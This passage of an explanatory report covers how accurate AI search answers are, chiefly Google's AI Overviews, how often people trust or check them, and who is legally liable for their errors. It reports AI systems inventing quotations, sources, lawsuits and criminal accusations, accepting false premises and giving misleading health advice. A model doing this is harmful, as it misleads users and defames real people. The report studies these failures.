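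The assistants did best on questions about settled facts. Problems other than sourcing were significant in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Outdated information was a frequent cause. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death, and Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date he died. Of the 1,053 replies that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, some of which were invented.

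Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones added by individual broadcasters, the assistants declined to answer only 17 times. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, that chatbots stopped declining questions as they gained access to live web search.

The 45% doesn't apply directly to Google's results page, because the journalists tested chatbots. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few users would do. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to pay for and credit their work. The products have also changed since the study, when Gemini ran on version 2.5 Flash, at least two generations behind the current models. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of replies with significant problems had fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in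 this study, though the share with accuracy problems had fallen only from 31% to 25%.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test in March 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked each tool to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 requests wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The 60% figure measures how often the tools failed to trace a passage to its source, which few people ask a search engine to do. It is the highest of the commonly quoted figures, and people often treat it as a general error rate for AI search. The companies have since replaced the models that were tested.

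The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, and other organisations have run their own tests. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also claims that 90% of those answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure depends heavily on what the company regards as biased.

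### Tests since May 2026

Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, after Oumi and Xu and colleagues had finished collecting answers. The best evidence on Google's search features since then comes from Common Sense Media, which tested them between 19 May and 1 July. It doesn't say which model produced the answers, and Google may not have used Gemini 3.5 for all of them.

| Type of question | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
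|---|---|---|
| Settled facts: answered correctly | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| News from the past few days: fully accurate | about 75% | about 75% |
| False premise: rejected | about 50% | about 80% |

The first row is close to Oumi's results, although the questions were different and included current officeholders and sports records. The other two rows cover kinds of questions that SimpleQA leaves out. When the testers asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", an AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named the defendant. On recent news, the answers usually got the general account right but the details wrong. During a disease outbreak, for example, both features named the right disease but gave case numbers that didn't match the official ones.

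AI Mode handled false premises much better than AI Overviews did, so Google evidently had a better method than the one it used at the top of the results page.

Common Sense Media also repeated history questions word for word and found that 43% of the repeats differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. Most studies ask each question only once. Because answers vary, their results can give a fair average across many questions but are weak evidence about any one question.

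The testers used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, all in the San Francisco area. The news and false-premise tests together had only 280 prompts. Google saw a draft and said it had made changes to address some of the examples.

In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories from Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while ordinary search results failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%).

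The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, but Google's did much better than Bing's. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) therefore advises more caution with AI summaries "depending on the product". Google replied that the queries were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context and links.

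NPR's test is one of the few to compare AI answers with the links they displace. The Decoder criticised Oumi's analysis for lacking such a comparison, since websites are often wrong too. NPR's comparison only partly fills this gap, because it counted a page of links as a failure only if the relevant links offered nothing but false information. One good link among several bad ones was therefore enough to pass. AI answers had no such leeway, even though a reader who opened one of the bad links would also have been misled.

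Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods in the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots repeatedly presented old figures as current and described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Such a description may be true for some readers and wrong for others, and they can't tell which unless the answer says where the rules apply.

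### How many wrong answers an hour?

The Times used Oumi's error rate to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. It started from Google's figure of more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If 9% of those produced a wrong answer, the total would be about 51 million an hour.

That calculation assumes that every search shows an AI answer, but Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their queries. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million AI answers an hour. With the same 9% error rate, about 7 million of those would be wrong, which is about a seventh of the earlier total.

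Other published totals differ because they use different values for the error rate and the share of searches that get an AI answer. TechSpot gives more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which matches a 10% error rate with AI answers on every search. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives up to 225 billion a year, or about 600 million a day, which matches a 9% error rate with AI answers on half of all searches.

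| Searches with an AI answer | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour | Wrong answers per year | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million | 500 billion | TechSpot |
| 100% | 9% | 51 million | 450 billion | Miami Herald |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million | 225 billion | Chandler |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million | 62 billion | Rate measured by Xu and colleagues |

The figure of seven million is also uncertain. Trending queries are often just the names of two sports teams, which rarely bring up an AI Overview, so the share of all searches that show one could be higher. Counting each repeated query once raises the share to 16.0%, which gives about 8 million wrong answers an hour. Common Sense Media writes that AI answers appear on most US queries, though it cites no measurement of its own. If that is right, there are more than 26 million wrong answers an hour.

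The error rate is just as uncertain, since the 9% figure comes from trivia questions chosen to be difficult. If AI answers appear on 13.7% of searches, an error rate of 3% would produce about 2 million wrong answers an hour, and a rate of 25%, similar to the results for recent news, would produce about 20 million. Google could narrow this range considerably by publishing the share of searches that show an AI Overview.

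## Who is exposed to wrong answers, and do they check them?

Most American adults see AI answers on Google, and few open the pages those answers cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. That month, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI Overview.

AI Overviews appeared for 18% of the panel's 68,879 different searches. This figure is a year older than the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, but it is probably a better guide to ordinary searching. If AI Overviews appeared for 18% of all Google searches and 9% of them were wrong, as with Oumi's trivia questions, Google would show about 9 million wrong answers an hour.

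### Who sees the answers

Longer queries produced AI answers more often in the Pew data too, from 8% of searches with one or two words to 53% of those with ten or more. The subject also matters. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024 and got an AI answer for 51% of health queries but only 5% of shopping queries. The country made little difference. Only 1% of searches that mentioned Covid produced an AI answer, which suggests that Google was withholding them on that subject.

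Children also see the answers. In July 2026 Common Sense Media rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for them. Google replied that the testers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). It added that parents can turn Search off. Doing so removes the links along with the AI.

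*Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that some answers on desktop computers had lost the "AI Overview" label, which identifies the text as AI-written. The mobile versions still had the label.

### What people do next

Pew's researchers looked at what people did right after a search. When the page had an AI Overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

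These gaps could arise because AI Overviews appear for different kinds of query. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same data with a statistical model that allowed for the form of each query and each person's habits. For short queries that weren't questions, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when an AI Overview appeared. The gap narrowed as queries got longer, and for a ten-word question the estimates imply odds about a fifth lower, though that figure is imprecise. Many health questions are long, so AI Overviews may reduce clicks in those searches by less than the averages suggest.

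The data can't show that AI Overviews caused the drop. People who want a quick fact may word their queries in a way that brings up an AI Overview, and they might not have clicked anything anyway. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview, so some people will have seen a different page when they searched in March.

Pew's figures show that people rarely click the links cited in an AI Overview, which are the most direct way to check an answer. The figures don't give a value for *r*, the share of wrong answers that readers rely on, because people who don't click a link don't necessarily believe the answer. Some people who saw an AI Overview may have searched again or asked a friend, and even without one, people clicked no result on 85% of visits.

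### Links, warnings and trust

Li and Aral also ran a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. In March and April 2024 they randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to six groups. Everyone read the same nine answers, which Google's AI had written on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The researchers showed one group the answers as ordinary search results and said that no AI had written them. The other five groups knew that the text came from an AI, and four of these also saw an extra feature, such as links. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

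| Change to the AI answer | Trust (points) | Willingness to share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty shown in colour | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| One link replaced by a bad one | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The first four rows compare each version with a plain AI answer, and the last compares answers with a bad link to answers with only valid links. All the effects are small. The gain from links is less than a tenth of the typical spread in people's ratings.

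Bad links raised trust about as much as good ones. In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one for some participants, and trust barely changed. Even participants whose first answer contained a bad link, when they were spending the most time per page, didn't trust that answer measurably less. However, the other links still worked, and people filling in a paid survey had little reason to follow them. Someone worried about a real symptom might check more carefully.

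Showing uncertainty had the largest effect. Orange highlighting marked statements for which Google had found conflicting evidence or no evidence, and one version also marked well-supported statements in green. Li and Aral conclude that both versions lowered trust, but trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the average drop came from the orange-only version. Marking both kinds of statement might therefore warn readers about the weak ones without making them distrust the whole answer.

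In Li and Aral's study, participants with a college degree and frequent users of AI trusted the AI answers more than others did. Links raised trust most among people without a degree. People were more willing to share the same text when it was presented as ordinary search, so a missing AI label could remove a small source of caution. They also trusted the text more, but that difference was not statistically reliable when the researchers tested it a second way.

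The experiment used answers from January 2024, and people may react differently now that they see AI answers every day. Agnoli and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study that also found citations make people trust AI answers more. In Li and Aral's data, though, the effect varied by subject and was not significant for the questions on vaccines and universal healthcare.

Two of the nine answers already contained mistakes when Google produced them. The answer about vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range.

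### Pregnancy and baby care

Many people act on health information without asking a doctor. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 85% of pregnant women had searched Google for information about pregnancy. More than 80% said that what they found online had at least a medium influence on their decisions, but only 42% had checked it with their doctors.

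In April 2025, Hu and colleagues searched Google for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care and got an AI Overview for 84% of them. On 322 results pages, Google also showed a featured snippet, a boxed passage copied from a single website. The researchers compared the two by hand and found conflicts on 32% of those pages. About 2% of the pages had direct contradictions, such as "safe" in one box and "unsafe" in the other, and 19% had mismatched numbers. Most of the other conflicts involved conditions or levels of risk, such as an age limit that only one box mentioned.

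A conflict doesn't show which box was wrong, so 32% is not an error rate for AI Overviews. But a parent who read both would often have had to choose between two ages or durations with no help from the page. The conflict rate rose to 41% when the researchers compared only the highlighted text, which may be all a hurried reader sees.

Only 11% of the AI Overviews advised readers to consult a health professional, compared with 7% of the snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. The advice would add little to an answer about when babies start to smile, for example, but could matter a great deal in one about taking a medicine during pregnancy.

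The audit also shows that Google was withholding some bad answers from users. In 157 cases, the page's code contained an AI Overview that Google had hidden. About 16% of these hidden answers had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and they often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material.

### Do good citations mean good answers?

Agnoli and colleagues tested a wider range of health questions in September 2026. They compared the pages cited in each AI Overview with the top five ordinary results for the same question. The AI Overviews cited only 44% of those top results. They cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer hospitals and government health services. The cited pages scored lower than the top results on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page named a qualified author or disclosed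 its funding. The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Many statements also lacked support. Agnoli and colleagues used Oumi's claim checker, corrected for its mistakes, and estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements they could check (range 45% to 69%). Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements. Xu and colleagues found much better support for health claims, but they used a different checker and a small sample of answers to simpler questions.

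Agnoli and colleagues judged the answers using the doctors' marking schemes, which had a median of 12 criteria per question. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to do the marking. On a sample of 3,000 graded examples, its marks agreed with doctors' marks slightly more closely than doctors' marks agreed with one another.

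The AI Overviews earned 38% of the available points, scoring 54% on accuracy and 22% on completeness. Even on accuracy, most of the points they lost were for omissions, so the low total doesn't mean that most of what they told readers was false. The marking schemes were also designed for somewhat longer chatbot replies, which puts short summaries at a disadvantage. On 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 95% of the AI Overviews gave one with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

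How well the sources supported an answer had almost no relationship to the answer's score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers with more credible sources were slightly better when credibility was measured on one scale (0.10) and slightly worse when it was measured on another (−0.05).

Imperfect measurement could be part of the reason. The claim checker agreed with human coders only 81% of the time, and random mistakes of that kind push a correlation towards zero. But a comparison that doesn't depend on the checker gave a similar result. AI Overviews scored 40% without citations and 39% with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write largely from its training, or that Google may find links to fit an answer after the model writes it. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their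 data.

Links can still help readers who open them and compare them with the answer. But the mere presence of links is a poor guide to an answer's quality, and Li and Aral's experiment suggests that many readers rely on it.

### The liver test summaries

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that some of Google's AI health summaries were misleading. Google then removed its AI answers for two queries, one about the normal range for liver blood tests and one about the normal range for liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither query still produced an AI answer.

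Critics complained that the summaries ignored factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, which can affect what counts as a normal result. A patient who used the wrong range could mistake an abnormal result for a normal one and put off seeing a doctor. The same answer could be roughly right for another patient, so an evaluation that marks each answer as right or wrong might miss the problem.

Google told The Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* notes that slight rewordings of the two queries could still bring up AI Overviews. Google had therefore removed the answers for particular wordings, but not for every rewording of the same question.

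Google had said that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. In a later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Andrew Gregory accuses the company of playing down these warnings on medical answers.

In November 2026 Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and other health charities in an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information. The charities want AI companies to rely on trusted UK sources and direct people to support services. They also want proper monitoring of the effects on patient safety, which would help to measure *h*, the harm from relying on a wrong answer.

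### What would the same person have learned from the links?

An AI answer harms readers only if they would have been better off without it. Some evidence suggests that people value the answers. According to *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025), Pichai told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people generally preferred AI Overviews to traditional search for their speed and clarity.

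Neither finding shows that people end up better informed. People may be running more queries because they now bring more questions to Google, or because the first answer didn't help. They may also be satisfied with a wrong answer if they don't notice the error. That limits the weight of Google's testimony, given at the remedies hearing, that AI answers make users more satisfied.

The older results page had flaws too. In Hu and colleagues' audit, 89% of featured snippets were highly relevant to the question, compared with 97% of AI Overviews, and the snippets included medical safeguards even less often. Agnoli and colleagues found slightly better sources among the ordinary links, but they didn't score those pages against the doctors' criteria, so their study can't show whether someone who read the links would have known more.

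In a hypothetical example, 100 people look up a symptom using only links. Sixty find the right advice, 10 find wrong advice and 30 give up. With an AI answer, 85 might get the right advice and 15 the wrong advice, so it would help 25 more people and mislead five more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to act on wrong advice than to have none. The five extra errors might be acceptable for a mild rash, but they could outweigh the benefit for chest pain.

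A direct test would randomly show people either an AI answer or only links, then ask what they believed and would do. Li and Aral showed every group the same text, so they measured trust rather than learning. *The Washington Post* ran a field experiment closer to normal use on its own website in late 2024. It showed 10,922 readers an AI answer above the search results, while 26,639 others saw ordinary results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses what they read next, but both groups were searching one newspaper's articles, which are a more reliable source than the open web.

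### One provider, the same error

When a search engine returns a list of links, people who type the same query can open different pages. A writer on a BMJ blog argues that AI summaries replace browsing diverse sources with "a single, seemingly definitive response". When most people use the same search engine, a mistake in that response can reach all of them.

Suppose that a million people ask the same question and every search engine has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. On average, 100,000 people will get a wrong answer whether they all use one engine or divide equally among ten. But the chance that all million get a wrong answer is 10% with one engine and one in ten billion with ten engines that make mistakes independently. Errors that reach only some of the people would be more common with ten engines, since at least one of them would be wrong about 65% of the time.

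A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same source as the first. If two relatives use different engines, each independently wrong 10% of the time, both get a wrong answer 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases only one of them is wrong, and the disagreement may prompt them to look further. If both get the same answer from the same engine, they are both wrong 10% of the time and never disagree, and their agreement may make them more confident.

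Real search engines fall somewhere between these extremes. Common Sense Media found that Google's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a million people would not all read the same text. But Hu and colleagues ran their health queries from five locations and found no significant differences in when AI Overviews appeared or what they contained. Rival engines can also repeat the same mistake if they draw on the same bad web page, so ten engines wouldn't guarantee ten independent answers.

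Central control has a clear advantage: a single correction reaches everyone. When Google withdrew the liver test summaries, it removed them for all users of those queries at once. But it acted after a newspaper had pointed out the problem, and until then anyone who searched for the test ranges could have received the same misleading advice.

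## Who is legally responsible for a wrong answer?

A search engine that links to a false web page is rarely liable for what the page contains, while a company that publishes its own false statement can be. AI answers don't clearly belong to either category. German courts have twice ordered Google to stop giving particular false answers about a person or company. In the United States, two defamation suits over Google's AI have not yet led to a ruling on liability, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether the law that protects search engines also covers AI answers. Someone who follows wrong advice in an AI answer is in a weaker legal position than someone the answer falsely describes.

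### Section 230 and AI answers

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a website falsely accuses a builder of fraud, the builder can sue whoever wrote the page but not Google for linking to it. A service loses this protection for any information it helped to create or develop.

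The argument for protecting AI answers is that they extend what search engines already do. Google's software selects material from other people's pages, and courts have protected automated selection and editing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search extract had run together a case about indecency with a minor and the name of a man whose unrelated case came next in the same legal document. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated editing had not materially contributed to the content.

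The argument against Section 230 protection for AI Overviews is that a language model writes new sentences. Some claims in AI Overviews appear on none of the cited pages, and if nobody else made a claim, it is hard to say that someone else provided it. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. The Court decided the case without ruling on the law's scope.

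Google's liability could differ from one sentence of an answer to the next. The advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article, so Google could plausibly argue that someone else had provided it, but a lawsuit invented by the AI has no outside author. The hardest cases are likely to be answers that combine two accurate pages into a false claim, for example by attributing one person's conviction to another.

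The closest US rulings concern advertising. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled in two cases about allegedly fraudulent adverts on Meta's platforms and reached different conclusions on Section 230, according to the law firm Finnegan. In one of them, *Bouck v. Meta*, the judge allowed claims that Meta had helped scammers create the adverts to proceed. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the theory behind the ruling is that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, and other courts need not follow the decision.

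A firm answer from an appeals court could take years. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal immediately against rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection (Judge Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A company that loses the Section 230 argument early in a case there will therefore usually have to keep litigating before it can appeal, which puts more pressure on it to settle.

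### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company sued Google for defamation in state court in March 2025.

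The complaint alleges that an AI Overview cited numerous sources for the claim, none of which contained it. It also describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. These are its own figures, and it will have to prove that the AI answers caused the losses.

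Google tried to move the case to federal court. A federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable, and no decision on that question has been reported since.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier suits over AI output because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of specific losses. In US law, a private plaintiff can usually recover proven losses by showing that the defendant was negligent. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

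### Robby Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October that year, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a fictitious criminal record. He also alleges that the tools made up sources. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

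Google asked the court to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, arguing that Starbuck had given no facts to show that he had suffered damage, that anyone else had received the statements, or that Google had acted with actual malice. In July 2026 a Delaware judge rejected all three arguments and allowed the case to proceed (Adams, 2026). Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on Section 230, so the ruling did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory or whether Section 230 protects Google.

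The decision is a modest victory for Starbuck because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible. For example, he alleges that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output. Adams replied that the output might be accurate and left the matter for discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Language models do not normally have access to usage records, so the number is probably fabricated too.

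Starbuck's letters to Google may be better evidence. Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements on 14 August. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, that could help prove actual malice. But the court has not seen the letters, and Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence of what particular people at Google knew.

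### The German rulings

German law gives people a faster remedy. If a false statement violates someone's rights, they can seek an injunction without having to prove fault. The injunction can target a *Störer*, a person or company that caused or contributed to the violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine showing ordinary links has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation.

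In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), declined to extend that rule to AI Overviews. Someone had searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps run by unrelated companies. The publisher complained to Google on 2 February, by email and then through its online form, but a search eight days later produced a similar answer.

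The court held that the AI Overview was Google's own statement. Google's AI had evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and had made claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher. The court considered it feasible for Google to check the answer because Google could have compared it with those pages without contacting their authors. It also reasoned that people need links to find their way around the web but can manage without AI summaries.

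It also argued that if an AI Overview contains a claim that no website made, the victim cannot sue any website for it. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed closer examination might then have no remedy against anyone.

The court therefore rejected Google's defence under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which limits the liability of companies that host information supplied by their users. It banned most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

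A court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to AI Mode in September. A doctor had found that searching for his name produced an account of another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes. He told Google the same day, and it refused to act. The court issued an injunction less than four weeks later, according to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026). It said that Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This test is doubtful because a language model may also agree with a mistaken complaint. Comparing the answer with the cited pages would avoid that problem.

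A Berlin court took the opposite view on whose content an AI answer is. A perfume company had complained that Google's AI answers used its trademarks to recommend cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the complaint on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. It held that AI Overviews and AI Mode are a new format for search results, that users understand this, and that the content of the answers depends entirely on what other people have published.

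The two outcomes are compatible because the legal tests differ. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, whereas the Munich case was about false claims. The perfume company also chose not to argue that Google had ignored a warning. But the Berlin court's description of the technology is hard to reconcile with the evidence that AI Overviews contain claims that appear in none of their sources.

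An earlier case shows that a claimant still has to prove the answer false. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for an incorrect AI Overview. It dismissed the complaint, brought by plastic surgeons, because it found the answer accurate when read in full. All these decisions come from lower courts and don't bind other judges. The Munich and Aachen orders only forbid Google to repeat particular claims. To win damages in Germany, a claimant would generally have to prove fault.

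### What a disclaimer does

A warning such as "AI responses may include mistakes" does not give a company general immunity. In a US defamation case, though, it may show that a reasonable reader would not have taken the text as fact, and it may count as evidence that the company was not careless or malicious.

Both arguments helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won after discovery showed which warnings the journalist had seen and that he had not believed the claim. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew its product could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone there knew this answer was likely to be false.

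Google cited *Walters* against Starbuck. Adams declined to follow it so early in the lawsuit, because the court did not yet know what Google's disclaimers contained, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. Those details could also weaken a defence based on disclaimers for AI Overviews. The journalist in *Walters* chose to use a chatbot, whereas people get AI Overviews without asking for them.

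Google argued in Munich that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court, LG München I, replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to headlines, since many people read nothing else. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Pew found that people rarely click the cited sources, which supports the court's view of how people read these answers.

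A general warning that AI can make mistakes probably protects a company least after someone has reported a specific error, because the company then knows about that error. Both the Aachen order and Starbuck's case rely on what Google did after receiving such a report.

### Harm from wrong advice

Defamation law does not help someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of an AI answer, since the answer contains nothing false about that person. They would usually have to show that Google owed them a duty of care, that it was negligent, and that they were injured because they relied on the answer. Proving what the answer was can also be difficult, because the text changes between searches. Pfitzer advises people who find false claims about themselves to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time, which would also help in an injury case.

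US courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's work. Google would probably cite that case, but an AI answer has no separate author whose work Google merely published. The court also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

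Injured users may also be able to bring product liability claims. In 2025, after the death of a teenager, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI and its co-defendant Google to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never reached a verdict.

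A business may owe more to its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's wrong account of its fare rules when buying a ticket. The airline was describing its own terms to a customer. A person who asks Google about a rash has no comparable relationship with the company, which makes a duty of care harder to establish.

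### The new EU product rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems that companies supply for free. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation in some technically complex cases.

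The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. A company in Wolf River's position could not claim compensation under it, and neither could someone who lost money by following an AI answer about investments.

It is unclear whether the directive covers injuries from wrong information in an AI answer. Its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, exclude information from the definition of a product and give the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021, under the old rules, that an Austrian newspaper containing wrong advice was not a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader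 who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

If courts treat an AI answer like that newspaper column, an injured reader will have no claim under the directive. The reader's better argument is that the software itself is defective because it generates dangerous instructions. This argument is stronger against Google than it would be against a newspaper, since the software produces the advice itself, but the rules are too new for a court to have tested it. If it succeeds, a disclaimer alone will not defeat the claim, because companies cannot contract out of liability under the directive. The European Commission also proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

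The DSA gives regulators more power than it gives injured users. It requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as serious harm to public health, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were managing the risks of generative AI in search, including hallucinations. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but one wrong answer does not prove that a company failed to manage its risks properly. The Commission could therefore make Google address a pattern of dangerous health answers even if the people harmed by them receive no compensation.

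## Why was Google Search held to be an illegal monopoly?

On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it their exclusive default search engine.

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. Another 38 states and territories, led by Colorado, brought a second suit, and the court combined the two. The case was about ordinary search. The court later noted that no witness at trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines.

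To win a Section 2 case, a plaintiff has to prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it excluded rivals.

### The two markets

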